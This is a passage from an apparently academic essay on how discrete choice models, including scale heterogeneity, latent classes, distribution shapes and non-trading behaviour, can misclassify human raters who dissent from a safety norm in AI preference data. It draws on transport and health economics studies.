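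The same test also failed on real survey data. In a survey of 318 people about compensating for damage to marine wildlife, Davis and colleagues separated out 68 who seemed to have answered at random. The test still did not reject common preferences at the 5% level (p = 0.08), because the model could multiply the shared weights for the 68 by a scale of about 0.00000002, which makes any weights look like indifference. Davis and colleagues recommend reporting the rescaled weights for each group, which would at least show that the erratic group's weights are indistinguishable from zero.

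### The generalised multinomial logit

From 1999 onwards, the choice modeller Jordan Louviere and colleagues argued that researchers were neglecting scale. According to Hess and Rose, they argued that some of the variation that random-coefficient models attribute to taste might really be variation in scale. A 2008 health study, *Estimating preferences for a dermatology consultation using Best-Worst Scaling*, reported that virtually all published applications of such models assumed constant noise, and that the resulting bias could be very large. Some researchers went further and suggested that people might agree about trade-offs more than previously thought. This would be good news for a developer, because much of the apparent disagreement about harm might then be noise.

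In 2010 Denzil Fiebig, Michael Keane and colleagues published the generalised multinomial logit, a model meant to capture both kinds of variation. In it, a rater's weight on an attribute is

σ × mean + [γ + σ × (1 − γ)] × deviation,

where σ is the rater's scale, the mean is the population's average weight, and the deviation is the rater's personal difference from it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, controls how far scale also multiplies the deviation. Many applications set it to 0, which leaves σ × (mean + deviation).

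Suppose the mean harm weight is 2. A rater with no deviation from the mean and a scale of 2 has a measured weight of 4, and so does a rater with a deviation of 2 and a scale of 1. The model can divide variation between scale and deviations only because it assumes a distribution for each. Scale is lognormal, and therefore skewed and always positive, while deviations are usually normal and are independent across attributes. According to Hess and Rose, Fiebig and colleagues conceded that their model could be read as simply allowing more flexible distributions. Greene and Hensher, who applied the model in the same year, treated scale and taste as separately measured.

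### What the Danish route choices showed

Hess and Rose replied in 2012 that the more modest reading was the only correct one. They used 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark, each between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. When they let scale vary between people but kept everyone's trade-off between time and cost the same, the log-likelihood rose from −11,379 to −10,257 for one extra parameter. Varying scale was the model's only way to represent differences between people, so this large improvement isn't strong evidence that they differed in scale. The model's estimate of the value of an hour saved also fell from about 38 kroner to 9.

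They then let the time and cost weights vary. With correlated normal distributions, adding a separate scale improved the log-likelihood by another 307. With lognormal distributions, the result depended on whether the model allowed the two weights to be correlated. The last column below, calculated from their estimates, shows how much the value of time varies between people, measured by the standard deviation of its logarithm.

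| Lognormal time and cost weights | Log-likelihood | Spread of log scale | Spread of log value of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, no separate scale | −9,463 | none | 2.04 |
| Independent, separate scale | −9,326 | 1.86 | 1.53 |
| Correlated, no separate scale | −9,327 | none | 1.55 |
| Correlated, separate scale | −9,324 | 0.12 | 1.53 |

The second and third models fit equally well because they are the same model. The product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal, so a shared scale is one way to make the two weights correlated. But a researcher who saw only the second model would report large differences in scale, because the estimated spread of scale is 18 times its standard error. In the fourth model, which allows both explanations, the spread is smaller than its standard error.

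If scale is independent of taste, the ambiguity comes down to one equation:

covariance of log measured weights = variance of log scale + covariance of log underlying weights.

The data determine only the left side, which is about 3.3 here. Given the third model's estimates, the variance of log scale could be anything from zero to about 3.5 without changing any choice probability. If it is zero, people who dislike long journeys also tend to dislike high costs. If it is about 3.5, nearly all the variation in the time weight comes from scale.

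The estimate of how much people disagree did change between models. The first model allows neither correlation between the weights nor variation in scale, so it treats variation shared by both weights as variation in the trade-off. In that model, moving up one standard deviation multiplies a person's value of time by 7.7, compared with about 4.7 in the other three. A developer who assumes that harm and style weights are independent could overestimate disagreement between raters in the same way.

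### One number for every correlation

Hess and Train extended the argument to the other standard models in 2017, without new data. A model with ten attributes has 45 correlations between pairs of weights. The usual generalised multinomial logit replaces them with one scale parameter, which captures as much of the correlation as it can, whatever its source.

One example is people choosing household appliances. Those who respond to rebates may also respond to cheap financing, which makes the weights on the two positively correlated. People who dislike borrowing may prefer rebates, which lowers the correlation. Differences in scale, meaning how consistently people choose, also raise it. If the estimated correlation is 0.3, we cannot tell from the choices how much each source contributed.

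The latent-class logit doesn't separate differences in taste from differences in scale either. Its classes can differ in scale, in taste or in both. A "scale-adjusted" version adds differences in scale within each class, but Hess and Train show that this extra parameter also captures every other source of correlation within the class. A researcher can conclude at most that the correlations are compatible with scale being their only source, and shouldn't assume even that in advance. Keane and Wasi compared models on ten datasets in 2013, and Hess and Train report that different restrictions fitted best on different datasets.

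None of this refutes Louviere's original worry. Hess and Rose accept that people probably differ in scale, and they encourage researchers to explain these differences with outside information, such as people's characteristics or separate measures of how engaged they were with the survey. Asking a rater the same question twice measures consistency, but a rater can be consistent because of a high scale or large underlying weights.

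### Careless answers in health surveys

Health economists rarely checked whether the groups they compared differed in scale. Wright, Vass and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for Scale Heterogeneity in Healthcare-Related Discrete Choice Experiments*, found 278 studies that compared the preferences of different groups. Only 49 discussed scale, and 18 used a formal method to account for it between groups. About 20 tested for differences in scale, and 13 of those found them. Researchers may have been more likely to test when they suspected a problem, so the proportion may not apply to the other studies. The counts also don't show how often accounting for scale overturned a conclusion about patients' preferences.

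*Using discrete choice experiments to understand preferences for quality of life* (Flynn, Louviere and colleagues, 2010) compared an ordinary logit with latent-class models that let noise vary, using a quality-of-life questionnaire, and warned that getting the noise wrong biases the estimated values. *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument* (Flynn, Huynh and colleagues, 2013) later studied 413 British adults and found two classes that differed in preferences and two that differed in scale, meaning how consistently people chose. The data therefore did not support a single set of values with uniform noise, but the researchers had limited ability to say what distinguished the classes. If Hess and Train are right, the scale classes may partly reflect differences in taste.

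Conclusions changed more clearly when Davis and colleagues reanalysed a survey of 52 members of Chilean fishing organisations. The fishers had picked the most and least important reasons for not monitoring their fishing grounds. Estimates for the more consistent quarter of the sample showed several clear preferences among the reasons. For the other three quarters, the only clear result was that they avoided picking one reason as the most important. The ranking that all the fishers had seemed to share was mostly that of the more consistent quarter.

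Some researchers put erratic people in a class of their own, often called a garbage class. Jonker (2022), in *The Garbage Class Mixed Logit Model*, added one to the random-coefficient logit. In the simplest version for pairs, everyone in this class has weights of zero, so the probability of a rater's T choices is

(1 − g) × P(choices | random-coefficient logit) + g × (1/2)^T,

where g is the share of raters in the garbage class. Jonker reanalysed four experiments and found that the model could achieve the same effect as screening people by hand and excluding those with poor data. This makes it a convenient replacement for screening, though it doesn't show that either method removes only careless people.

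A choice model that requires positive harm weights and adds a garbage class for random clickers will classify the most consistent dissenters from a safety norm as careless. Suppose 20% of raters click at random, the rest have a harm weight of 2, and each judges eight pairs in which one response is a unit safer. A rater who picks the safer response four times has an 89% chance of belonging to the garbage class, and one who picks it six times has a 13% chance. Both results are sensible. But a rater who picks the less safe response all eight times has a chance above 99.9%, although random clicking would produce that sequence only once in 256 attempts. This happens because the model has no class for raters who consistently prefer the less safe response.

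### Rater consistency in reward learning

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (December 2025) models consistency explicitly. All raters share one reward function, and the model multiplies the gap in reward between two responses by each rater's scale, s, which the paper calls rationality. The scale is a known offset plus a weighted sum of recorded characteristics such as age and education. Without the offset, doubling every reward and halving every weight in s would leave all choices unchanged, so the paper assumes the offset is not zero everywhere and fixes its coefficient at 1.

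The offset settles the units, but it can't show that raters differ only in scale. That follows from assuming that they share a single reward. If they do, the method is useful because it gives less weight to erratic raters and puts confidence intervals around the rewards. If they don't, it will count some disagreement as irrationality. Suppose the shared reward has a harm weight of 2 and a style weight of 1, and one rater has the same style weight but doesn't care about harm. For close pairs in which harm and style vary independently and by similar amounts, the best-fitting scale for this rater is about 0.2. A rater with a harm weight of −2 would get about −0.6. The paper describes raters with negative scales as non-expert or even adversarial. Allowing negative scales removes the protection that a positive scale gives to the signs of the weights.

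The paper fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from 1,500 raters in PRISM. Raters aged 55 to 64 scored 0.283 higher in rationality than the baseline group, and those somewhat familiar with language models scored 0.203 higher. Fluent English added only 0.009. Older raters may well be more careful, but their tastes may also just be closer to the fitted reward. The confidence intervals don't distinguish these explanations, because they are calculated on the assumption that all raters share the same reward. They are probably also too narrow (0.277 to 0.289 for ages 55 to 64), because the calculation treats all comparisons as independent, even though each rater supplied about 28 on average. The same ambiguity arises in MixDPO, which lets the strength of preferences vary at random, since a weak preference could reflect either taste or noise.

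### Ratios of weights

Dividing one weight by another removes scale, because the same α multiplies both. The raters with weights of (2, 1) and (4, 2) both have a ratio of 2. Economists usually divide by the weight on price, which gives a person's willingness to pay for an attribute. Raters pay nothing for responses, but clarity could play the same role if everyone prefers clearer writing. Utility then becomes

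u = c × (clarity + v × harm avoidance + w × style),

where c is the clarity weight, v is how much clarity a rater would give up for one unit of safety, and w is the same for style.

Economists call this working in willingness-to-pay space. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) shows that it uses the same utility function as the ordinary model, written differently, though many papers treat the two as rivals. With a single set of weights, both versions give identical fits, ratios and standard errors. This also holds for the latent-class logit, as long as no class has a clarity weight of zero.

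The two versions do make different restrictions easy to impose. Setting v equal across classes means all raters trade safety for clarity at the same rate. Setting the harm weight equal means raters who care more about clarity give up less of it for safety. Classes with harm and clarity weights of (2, 1) and (4, 2) satisfy the first restriction and violate the second, while classes with (2, 1) and (2, 4) do the reverse. For a developer, the first restriction is more useful to test because differences in scale can't violate it. The style ratio w can still vary, so the test allows raters to share a trade-off on safety while differing in their tastes in style.

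Ratios work badly when the denominator can be close to zero. The style weight would be a poor denominator, since some raters like warm, expansive answers and others don't. Two raters with a harm weight of 2 and style weights of 0.1 and −0.1 would behave almost identically, but their harm-to-style ratios would be 20 and −20. Hess and Train note that if the weight in the denominator has a normal distribution, the average ratio doesn't exist.

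If c and v have continuous distributions and are assumed to be independent, raters who care more about clarity must on average care more about safety too. For example, if c has a mean of 1, v has a mean of 2 and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, Hess's formula gives a correlation of 0.87 between the clarity and harm weights. If the weights are independent instead, raters who care more about clarity tend to have a lower v. Hess shows that for lognormal distributions, the two versions are equivalent when all the correlations are estimated.

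A ratio also can't show which attribute raters disagree about. Suppose two raters have measured harm and clarity weights of (2, 1) and (2, 4), so their ratios are 2 and 0.5. If both have a scale of 1, they care equally about harm and differ over clarity. But if the second rater has a scale of 4, the underlying weights are 0.5 and 1, so the two agree about clarity and differ over harm. A developer who says the disagreement is about harm has to assume that the raters value clarity equally, which their choices can't confirm.

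## How much do the model's assumptions decide who seems to dissent?

In the random-coefficient logit, the number of raters with negative harm weights depends heavily on the shape that the researcher assumes for the distribution of weights, even though a rater's scale affects only the size of a weight and not its sign. A normal distribution with a positive mean always puts some raters below zero, and their share grows with the standard deviation. A lognormal distribution allows only positive weights, so it implies that nobody dissents, whatever the data are.

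| Shape with a mean of 2 | Negative weights, standard deviation 1 | Negative weights, standard deviation 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.3% | 9.1% |
| Symmetric triangular | 1.7% | 10.4% |
| Uniform | 0% | 11.5% |
| Two equal groups | 0% | 0% |
| Lognormal | 0% | 0% |
| Upper limit for any shape | 20% | 36% |

The limits in the last row come from Cantelli's inequality. When each rater makes only a few choices, the data constrain the mean and the spread much more than the tail, so the estimated tail depends largely on the distribution shape the researcher chooses.

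### Travellers who seem to dislike saving time

Transport economists faced this problem two decades ago when they estimated the value of time, or how much a person would pay to shorten a journey by an hour. Some of their models implied that a sizeable minority would pay for longer journeys.

Cirillo and Axhausen (2004), in *Evidence on the distribution of values of travel time savings*, used six-week travel diaries covering 5,795 outings by 136 people in Karlsruhe, Germany. With normally distributed weights, about 10% of people had a zero or negative value of time. The time weight had a mean of −0.028 and a standard deviation of 0.021, the same ratio as a harm weight with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A normal curve with either pair of values puts 9.1% of people at zero or on the opposite side of zero from the mean.

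When the model accounted for the same person making several outings in a day, the share rose to 15%. But the same model implied that about 12% of people preferred to pay more for their journeys. Hardly anybody does, so the 15% is hard to believe.

Cirillo and Axhausen had reasons for thinking that some of the negative values were real. A traveller might be enjoying a conversation with a passenger, cycling home in the sun, or dreading whatever waits at the other end. Two earlier studies had found similar shares, 11% and 14%. The share also varied in a plausible way, from zero for commuting to 19% for workers' evening outings and 25% for the main outings of people who weren't working that day. Still, each of these shares was the tail of an assumed normal curve. In the version they published in 2006, Cirillo and Axhausen claim only that a small share of people "might not value time savings".

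Nobody knows the true weights of real travellers, so Hess, Bierlaire and Polak (2005) simulated choices in *Estimation of value of travel-time savings using mixed logit models*. They took the times, costs and frequencies of 4,306 real trips between Toronto and Montreal by air, car or rail, and gave each traveller a time weight drawn from a normal distribution. They set every positive draw to zero, so 16.5% of the simulated travellers didn't care about time and nobody disliked saving it. The other weights were the same for everyone.

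They fitted four models to these choices. One used Johnson's SB distribution, which has a flexible shape, and upper and lower limits that the researcher can estimate from the data.

| Time weight | Log-likelihood | Share who dislike saving time | Mean value of an hour (Canadian dollars) | Middle 95% of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | | 0% | 70 | 0 to 192 |
| Same for everyone | −3,171 | 0% | 14 | |
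| Normal | −3,008 | 12.4% | 109 | −76 to 293 |
| Johnson's SB | −3,010 | 0% | 101 | 1 to 187 |
| Lognormal | −3,031 | 0% | 120 | 7 to 590 |

The normal distribution fit best, but it implied that about an eighth of the travellers would pay to lose time. It is symmetric, so it had to extend past zero to match the many travellers with small negative weights. The lognormal wrongly implied that everyone cared about time at least a little, and its long upper tail greatly exaggerated how much some people cared. The SB distribution recovered the range of values almost perfectly, though its mean was still 45% too high.

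Economists have a theoretical reason to distrust estimates that put a negative value on saving travel time. In the standard theory of how people divide up their day, a traveller who enjoys the journey can always take longer than necessary, so a faster option can't make anyone worse off. No comparable theory rules out a rater who prefers less safe responses, so a developer can't dismiss negative harm weights on the same grounds.

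Hess and colleagues nevertheless advise against distributions that rule out the unexpected sign, because a wrong sign can be a useful warning that the model has left something out. For example, if a commuter walks to work by a longer route through a park and the model doesn't include scenery, the commuter will seem to prefer a longer trip. The same could easily happen with safety. Suppose every rater has a harm weight of 2, but half of them dislike a preachy tone enough to take 3 units off a response's utility. If the safer response is always the preachy one and the developer hasn't measured tone, half of the raters will seem to have a harm weight of −1. A lognormal distribution would hide the problem. A normal distribution would show it, but it would look like dissent about harm.

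They advise using a distribution with limits estimated from the data, and adding any attribute that might be correlated with travel time. If some time weights are still positive, they would rename the weight, since it evidently reflects more than time. They also suggest estimating each person's weight from that person's choices, because a tail of the distribution may correspond to very few actual people. This helps only when each person makes many choices, because otherwise the estimates inherit the distribution's assumed shape.

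### The tail that nobody asked about

A choice between a fast, expensive route and a slow, cheap one implies a price for time. If the fast route saves half an hour and costs 25 kroner more, the price is 50 kroner an hour, and a driver who declines it values time at less than that. The share of drivers who decline at each price therefore gives the distribution of the value of time, without assuming its shape.

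*Investigating the distribution of the value of travel time savings* (Fosgerau, 2004) used the Danish route choices that Hess and Rose later used to study scale. The price of saving an hour of travel ranged from 3 to 201 kroner, and 13% of drivers were willing to pay the highest price. The version published in 2006 reports the same result. The data show that these drivers value an hour at more than 201 kroner but not how much more, so the data don't determine the mean value.

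Fosgerau then fitted sixteen standard shapes to the same choices. Here are four of them.

| Shape | Log-likelihood | Mean value of an hour (kroner) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-triangular | −10,747 | 59 |
| Gamma | −10,749 | 71 |
| Johnson's SB | −10,749 | 96 |
| Lognormal | −10,761 | 251 |

The gamma and SB distributions fit equally well, but their means differ by a third. The SB distribution's estimated upper limit was about 104,000 kroner an hour, so estimating limits from data doesn't help much when the data stop at 201. The log-gamma distribution, which fitted a little worse than the lognormal, gave a mean of about 340 million kroner.

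The lower tail was just as sensitive. The best-fitting normal distribution has 42% of its area below zero, although no driver was offered a price below 3 kroner. Its log-likelihood of −10,822 was much worse than the gamma's, so a researcher who compared the two would have rejected the normal. Without that comparison, they might have reported that two-fifths of Danish drivers would pay for a longer journey. Fosgerau avoided this by counting negative values as zero.

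Adding drivers' sex, income and age, and details of their trips, explained enough of the variation that the remaining distribution fell within the range of the data. Fosgerau's preferred estimate of the mean was then 89 kroner, compared with 28 from a simple logit with the same variables. Even then, a lognormal distribution fit better than the more restricted SB distribution he preferred, and it gave a mean of 184 kroner. The analysis also treated each driver's choices as if they came from different people.

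A simpler remedy was to ask about higher prices. Börjesson, Fosgerau and Algers (2012), in *Catching the Tail*, repeated the experiment with 1,317 Swedish drivers and raised the top price from 25 to 50 euros an hour. At 25 euros, 87–93% of the drivers declined, roughly matching the Danish result. The exact share depended on whether the question presented the changes as gains or losses. Near 50 euros, almost everybody declined. The missing Danish tail therefore probably consisted of people who valued an hour at 25 to 50 euros.

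Once the data covered the tail, the assumed shape of the distribution mattered far less. Börjesson and colleagues compared a lognormal distribution with a more flexible one that had three extra parameters. The flexible version raised the log-likelihood by 19, which clearly rejected the lognormal. But when they cut off both distributions at 130 euros, both gave a mean value of 7.0 euros for an hour. Without the cut-off, the mean was 7.1 euros for the lognormal and 7.8 for the flexible distribution, because the flexible one put more people at prices that nobody had been offered.

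Neither study could have found drivers who disliked saving time. Such drivers would reveal this preference by choosing a route that is both slower and more expensive. Each Danish driver faced one choice that included such a route, but Fosgerau left these choices out and dropped the drivers who had picked the worse route. The Swedish model allowed only positive values of time. Excluding negative values is reasonable if they are impossible, but a developer who removed raters for preferring the less safe response would be assuming the norm that the data were supposed to test.

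In preference data, clarity can again stand in for price. Pairs in which the safer response is much less clear show how strongly raters favour safety. To find dissenters, a developer needs pairs in which the safer response is also clearer. Raters who like clear writing, understand the task and still consistently reject the safer, clearer response have negative harm weights, whatever shape the model assumes for the distribution of weights.

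### People who seem not to care

The same assumptions can also make people appear not to care about an attribute. Ignoring an attribute when choosing is called attribute non-attendance, and researchers usually estimate it with a latent-class logit that fixes the attribute's weight at zero in one class. The model estimates the size of that class and the weight in the other, and researchers have often interpreted the size as the share of people who ignore the attribute. But the model allows only two weights, so people who care a little have to be placed in one class or the other.

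Suppose half of the raters have a harm weight of 3 and half have 0.5, so nobody ignores harm. Each rater judges two pairs in which one response is a unit safer. The model above fits the answers exactly, but with 75% of raters at a weight of 2.01 and 25% at zero. A third answer from each rater would reveal the mistake in principle, because 2.7% of the real raters would pick the less safe response all three times, while the model predicts 3.2%. But that difference would reach twice its standard error only with about 4,000 raters.

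Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, looked for this error in three surveys. In the first, 368 British rail and bus commuters each chose ten times among three trips that differed in fare, travel time, crowding, delays and an information service. In the second, 996 British rail commuters made eight choices each. In the third, run by the airline LAN, 915 people each chose ten times among three flights.

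They first replaced the fixed zero with a weight that the model could estimate. If people in that class had been ignoring the attribute, the estimate should have stayed near zero. But only one of the six freed weights in the first survey, two of five in the second and two of seven in the third were statistically indistinguishable from zero. For the first survey, the fixed-zero model had implied that 44% of commuters ignored the fare. The freed model put 52% in a class that gave the fare about a fourteenth of the weight that the others did. Its log-likelihood was 106 higher, with six more parameters.

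The second change kept the class at zero but gave everyone else a lognormal distribution of weights instead of a single weight. This combined model can represent people who care a great deal, a little or not at all. Most of the estimated rates fell with this model.

| Survey and attribute | Share ignoring it, fixed-zero model | Share ignoring it, combined model |
|---|---|---|
| Rail and bus commuters, fare | 44% | 0% |
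| Rail and bus commuters, crowding | 79% | 0% |
| Rail commuters, fare | 39% | 16% |
| Rail commuters, free wifi | 94% | 80% |
| Airline survey, fare | 25% | 9% |
| Airline survey, refunds | 81% | 72% |

The large remaining shares for wifi and refunds are believable, since many people have no use for either. Hess and colleagues are less comfortable with the 16% and 9% who still seemed to ignore the fare. They suggest that this may be an artefact of hypothetical surveys, or that the fares varied too little to affect some people's choices. They also cite earlier studies with fixed-zero classes, in which the estimated share ignoring cost was as high as 90%, and argue that the whole literature needs reappraisal.

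But the figure of 0% also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. In the combined model for the first survey, 5% of commuters have a fare weight below 0.28, compared with a mean of about 11. A commuter with a weight of 0.28 picks the cheaper of two otherwise identical trips 57% of the time if it saves a pound and 80% if it saves five. Such a person would seem to ignore fares in a survey with small price differences. The lognormal distribution also rules out negative weights, so the combined model separates indifference from weak preferences by assuming that nobody dissents. For harm, a developer would need a distribution that allows indifference, weak preferences and dissent.

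Asking people whether they ignored an attribute doesn't settle the matter either. *Impact of unimportant attributes in stated choice surveys* (Hess, 2014) asked 916 rail travellers this after they had made their choices. About two-thirds said they had ignored free wifi, but their choices implied that they would pay £1.00 for it on average, compared with £5.02 for the other travellers. Those who said they had ignored seat reservations would pay £1.11 for them, compared with £5.67 for the others. The £1.00 average could mean that everyone who said they ignored wifi valued it slightly, or that a fifth of them valued it as much as the other travellers did and four-fifths ignored it.

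Health economists have run into the same problem. In a survey of Ethiopian health workers' job preferences, the usual latent-class model overstated how many workers ignored an attribute, because it counted those who gave the attribute little weight as ignoring it. A more flexible mixture model gave more reliable estimates. The share who ignored an attribute still differed between types of health worker, so some workers may have ignored attributes because the survey defined them poorly.

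Leaving out non-attendance, where people ignore an attribute, is still risky. *When Zeros Count* (Yegoryan, Guhl and Paetz, 2022) compared models across ten applications and found non-attendance in a range of settings. Neglecting it often made predictions worse. When some people liked a feature and others disliked it, neglecting non-attendance could also make preferences look less varied than they were. A plausible reason is that a cluster of indifferent people at zero narrows a single smooth distribution fitted to everyone. If some raters ignore harm and others want less safe responses, a model without a separate class for those who ignore harm could therefore understate how strongly the second group feels.

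The number of zero classes grows quickly with the number of attributes, and six attributes allow 64 combinations of attending and ignoring. Hess and colleagues kept this manageable by assuming that whether a person ignores one attribute is unrelated to whether they ignore another, and found that this reduced the fit only slightly. The assumption would be worse for careless raters. If 20% of raters click at random and the rest attend to both harm and style, then 20% ignore both, but the assumption would imply only 4%.

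### How many classes?

A researcher can add classes until one captures the indifferent people or the dissenters, instead of fixing a weight at zero. Researchers usually fit models with one class, two classes and so on, and stop when the improvement in fit no longer justifies the extra parameters. Under the Bayesian information criterion, each extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by at least half the logarithm of the sample size.

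This rule can miss a small group of dissenters for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. Suppose 200 raters each judge five pairs in which one response is a unit safer. Four raters have a harm weight of −2 and the rest have a weight of 2. Giving the four their own class raises the log-likelihood by about 12. If harm is the only attribute in the model, the class adds two parameters, its harm weight and its share of raters, and the rule accepts it because the required gain is only 5.3. If the model has ten attributes, the class adds eleven parameters and the required gain is 29. The extra weights are likely to improve the fit somewhat by matching chance patterns, but probably not enough, so the rule would merge the dissenters with everyone else. A developer can avoid this by letting the new class differ only in its harm weight.

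Estimates for small classes are also unstable. The four dissenters make only 20 choices in total, far too few to estimate ten weights. Even their harm weight is unreliable, because there is an 8% chance that they pick the less safe response all 20 times, which would make the best-fitting weight for the class infinitely negative.

The second survey by Hess and colleagues shows how a small class can end up with a weight of the wrong sign. When one class's weight on ticket flexibility was fixed at zero, the model put 91% of rail commuters in that class, and the other 9% seemed to dislike flexibility. The estimate for that 9% was almost six times its standard error, so it would have passed an ordinary significance test. When the researchers estimated the first class's weight instead of fixing it, the dislike disappeared. In the new model, 13% of commuters liked flexible tickets a lot, and 87%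 had a small positive weight that might have been zero. A developer who saw a result like the first one for harm could have wrongly reported that 9% of people wanted less safe responses.

Hess and colleagues warn that when more classes are added, the estimation often stops at a solution that isn't the best one or produces two classes with the same weights. They ran their own models from several starting points to reduce the first risk. If two runs end at nearly the same log-likelihood but only one of them shows a class dissenting, that is good evidence that the data are not enough to determine whether the class dissents.

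### Why a good fit doesn't settle the matter

A good fit is weak evidence that the dissenters a model finds are real. In the simulation by Hess, Bierlaire and Polak, the best-fitting model found dissenters who did not exist. A theorem by McFadden and Train helps to explain why fit is such weak evidence. They proved that a random-coefficient logit can approximate any random utility model in which utility is continuous and bounded, attributes and personal characteristics stay within fixed limits, the number of options is limited and exact ties never occur.

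In outline, the proof replaces each person's true utility with a polynomial that closely approximates it, then adds a very small amount of logit noise. The polynomial's coefficients vary from person to person and become the random weights. Those weights may apply to terms such as harm squared, or harm multiplied by length, instead of harm itself. For a rater who dislikes both reckless and overcautious responses, for example, one more unit of safety raises utility at the reckless end of the scale and lowers it at the overcautious end. A model could predict this rater's choices almost perfectly even if nothing in it could properly be called the rater's harm weight.

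The theorem therefore guarantees a good approximation whether or not raters share a norm, if the model is flexible enough. McFadden and Train write that the model "may simply be interpreted as a flexible approximation" to choice probabilities. A particular distribution shape or number of classes can still fit badly, which is why Hess and colleagues rejected the models with a class fixed at zero. McFadden and Train also offer a test of whether an assumed distribution is adequate, in which the researcher adds specially constructed variables to the model and checks whether they improve it. But several models can pass such tests and still identify different raters as dissenters, just as the gamma and SB distributions gave different estimates of the mean value of time.

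One sensible response is to fit several shapes, as Fosgerau did, and report how much the share of dissenters changes. Another is to assume no shape and calculate every share that is compatible with the data. This is possible when raters answer several questions of the same kind, their answers are independent, and their preferences stay the same.

In population B from earlier, 90% of raters have a harm weight of 2 and 10% have a weight of −2. If each rater judges two pairs that are one unit apart, the answers are consistent with any share of dissenters from zero to the 36% calculated earlier. With three such pairs, the share must lie between 5.7% and 15.1%. The lower figure would result if 5.7% of raters always picked the less safe response, 9.4% chose at random and the rest picked the safer response 89% of the time. The upper figure would result if the random choosers instead leaned very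 slightly towards the less safe response, because they would then count as dissenters too. Three answers per rater are therefore enough to prove that some raters dissent, without assuming a normal curve, a fixed number of classes or even the logit formula.

With a fourth answer, the range shrinks to a single value, 10%, because this population has only two kinds of rater. These figures assume an unlimited number of raters, and a sample of a few hundred would give wider ranges. If harm weights vary continuously, each additional answer narrows the range but never reduces it to a single value.

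## Does a refusal to trade reveal a constraint?

A rater who chooses the safer response every time may have a hard constraint on harm, which no gain in style can outweigh. The same choices can also come from a rater who gives harm a large but finite weight, or from one who rejects any response containing the word "bomb" without reading further.

### When every choice goes the same way

Suppose raters make n choices between responses that match in style, one of which is a unit safer, and they pick the safer one every time. If everyone has a harm weight of β, the log-likelihood is

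n × ln Λ(β) = −n × ln(1 + e^(−β)).

This rises towards zero as β grows but never reaches it, so no finite weight fits best. Software will stop at a large value that depends on its stopping rule and report a very large standard error. A Bayesian estimate stays finite, but only because of the prior. Letting weights vary doesn't help, since any distribution fits almost perfectly if it lies far enough above zero. Perfect agreement is good evidence that the weights share a sign, but it can't show whether they are equal.

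The choices do give a lower bound on the utility gap between the safer and less safe responses. If raters picked the less safe response at a rate of v, the probability of seeing no such picks in 300 independent choices would be (1 − v)^300. This drops to 5% when v is about 1%, so the developer can be 95% confident that v is below 1%. Under the logit formula, a rate below 1% means a utility gap above ln(0.99 / 0.01), or about 4.6.

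More choices raise this bound slowly. With 3,000 choices and no violations it is 6.9, and each further tenfold increase adds 2.3. Making the less safe response more attractive raises the bound much faster. If that response is ten units better in style and raters have a style weight of 1, then 300 choices with no violations imply a harm weight above 14.6. The developer would need about 6.6 million choices to get the same bound from pairs that match in style.

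The bound applies only to the trade-offs that raters saw. Raters with a harm weight of 4.6 and a style weight of 1 will choose the less safe response half the time when it is 4.6 units better in style. The bound is also an average. If the 300 choices came from 300 different people, up to about 2% of raters might not care about harm and pick either response at random.

Slips cause the opposite mistake. A rater who holds a hard constraint but clicks the wrong response one time in a hundred has a measured harm weight of 4.6 on these pairs, so a developer would wrongly conclude that five units of style could change this rater's mind.

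### Why people refuse to trade

Transport economists often encounter survey respondents who always choose the cheapest trip, or always the car. They call this non-trading, or lexicographic behaviour when it concerns a single attribute. Hess, Rose and Polak (2010), in *Non-trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data*, give three explanations. Respondents may have such strong preferences that nothing offered in the survey changes their choice. They may be bored, tired or confused and use a shortcut. Or they may be protesting, for example by rejecting every toll road in the hope of influencing policy. Without further information from the respondent, researchers generally cannot tell which explanation is right.

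In one dataset, 99 car users in South Yorkshire each made 12 choices between driving and a planned tram. Nearly half always chose the car. Many people in the survey said noise from building the tram had disturbed them, so some of the car users may have been protesting. Raters could have similar motives. For example, a rater who works for an AI company might reject every answer about weapons in the hope of changing the company's policy.

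Some non-trading happens by chance, and Rouwendal and Blaeij show in *Inconsistent and Lexicographic Choices in Stated Preference Analysis* that the ordinary logit predicts a certain amount of it. For example, a rater with a harm weight of 2 picks the safer of two otherwise equal responses 88% of the time. That rater has a 47% chance of picking the safer response in all of six such comparisons, and a 32% chance in all of nine.

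Researchers have often deleted non-traders, which can change the results a great deal. In the Danish route choices that Hess and Rose used to study scale, 16% of drivers always took the cheaper route and 6% always took the faster one. These drivers' choices give only an upper or a lower limit on the value of their time.

| Drivers included | Value of an hour (kroner) |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 38 |
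| Without those who always took the cheaper route | 56 |
| Without those who always took the faster route | 28 |
| Without either group | 44 |

Hess, Rose and Polak thought that the Danish results favoured removing such drivers, along with those who contradicted themselves, because the model then fitted better. This is a weak argument, since a model usually fits better after the researcher removes the people it describes badly. Hess and his colleagues also acknowledged that deletion can bias the results by selecting people according to the preferences under study. Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, raised the same concern in health economics, asking whether researchers who dropped answers that seemed irrational or lexicographic were investigating preferences or imposing them. If 30% of raters treat a safety norm as a hard constraint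 and the rest have a harm weight of 1, deleting the non-traders removes the constraint from the data.

People may most often refuse to trade because surveys offer them too little in return. Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007), in *Lexicographic answering in travel choice*, studied three Norwegian surveys in which people made sets of six or nine choices between two trips. Most attributes varied by only 25% either side of the person's usual trip. Depending on the survey and the set, 21–41% of people always chose the trip that was best on one particular attribute.

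Several findings suggest that people who never traded had strong preferences and weren't just being lazy. In the survey of car commuters, 77% of the non-trading answers came from people who had called the range of that attribute "very important", compared with 42% among those who traded. People with higher incomes were more likely to always choose the faster trip, and public transport users with lower incomes to always choose the cheaper one. There was no sign that non-trading increased as people got tired.

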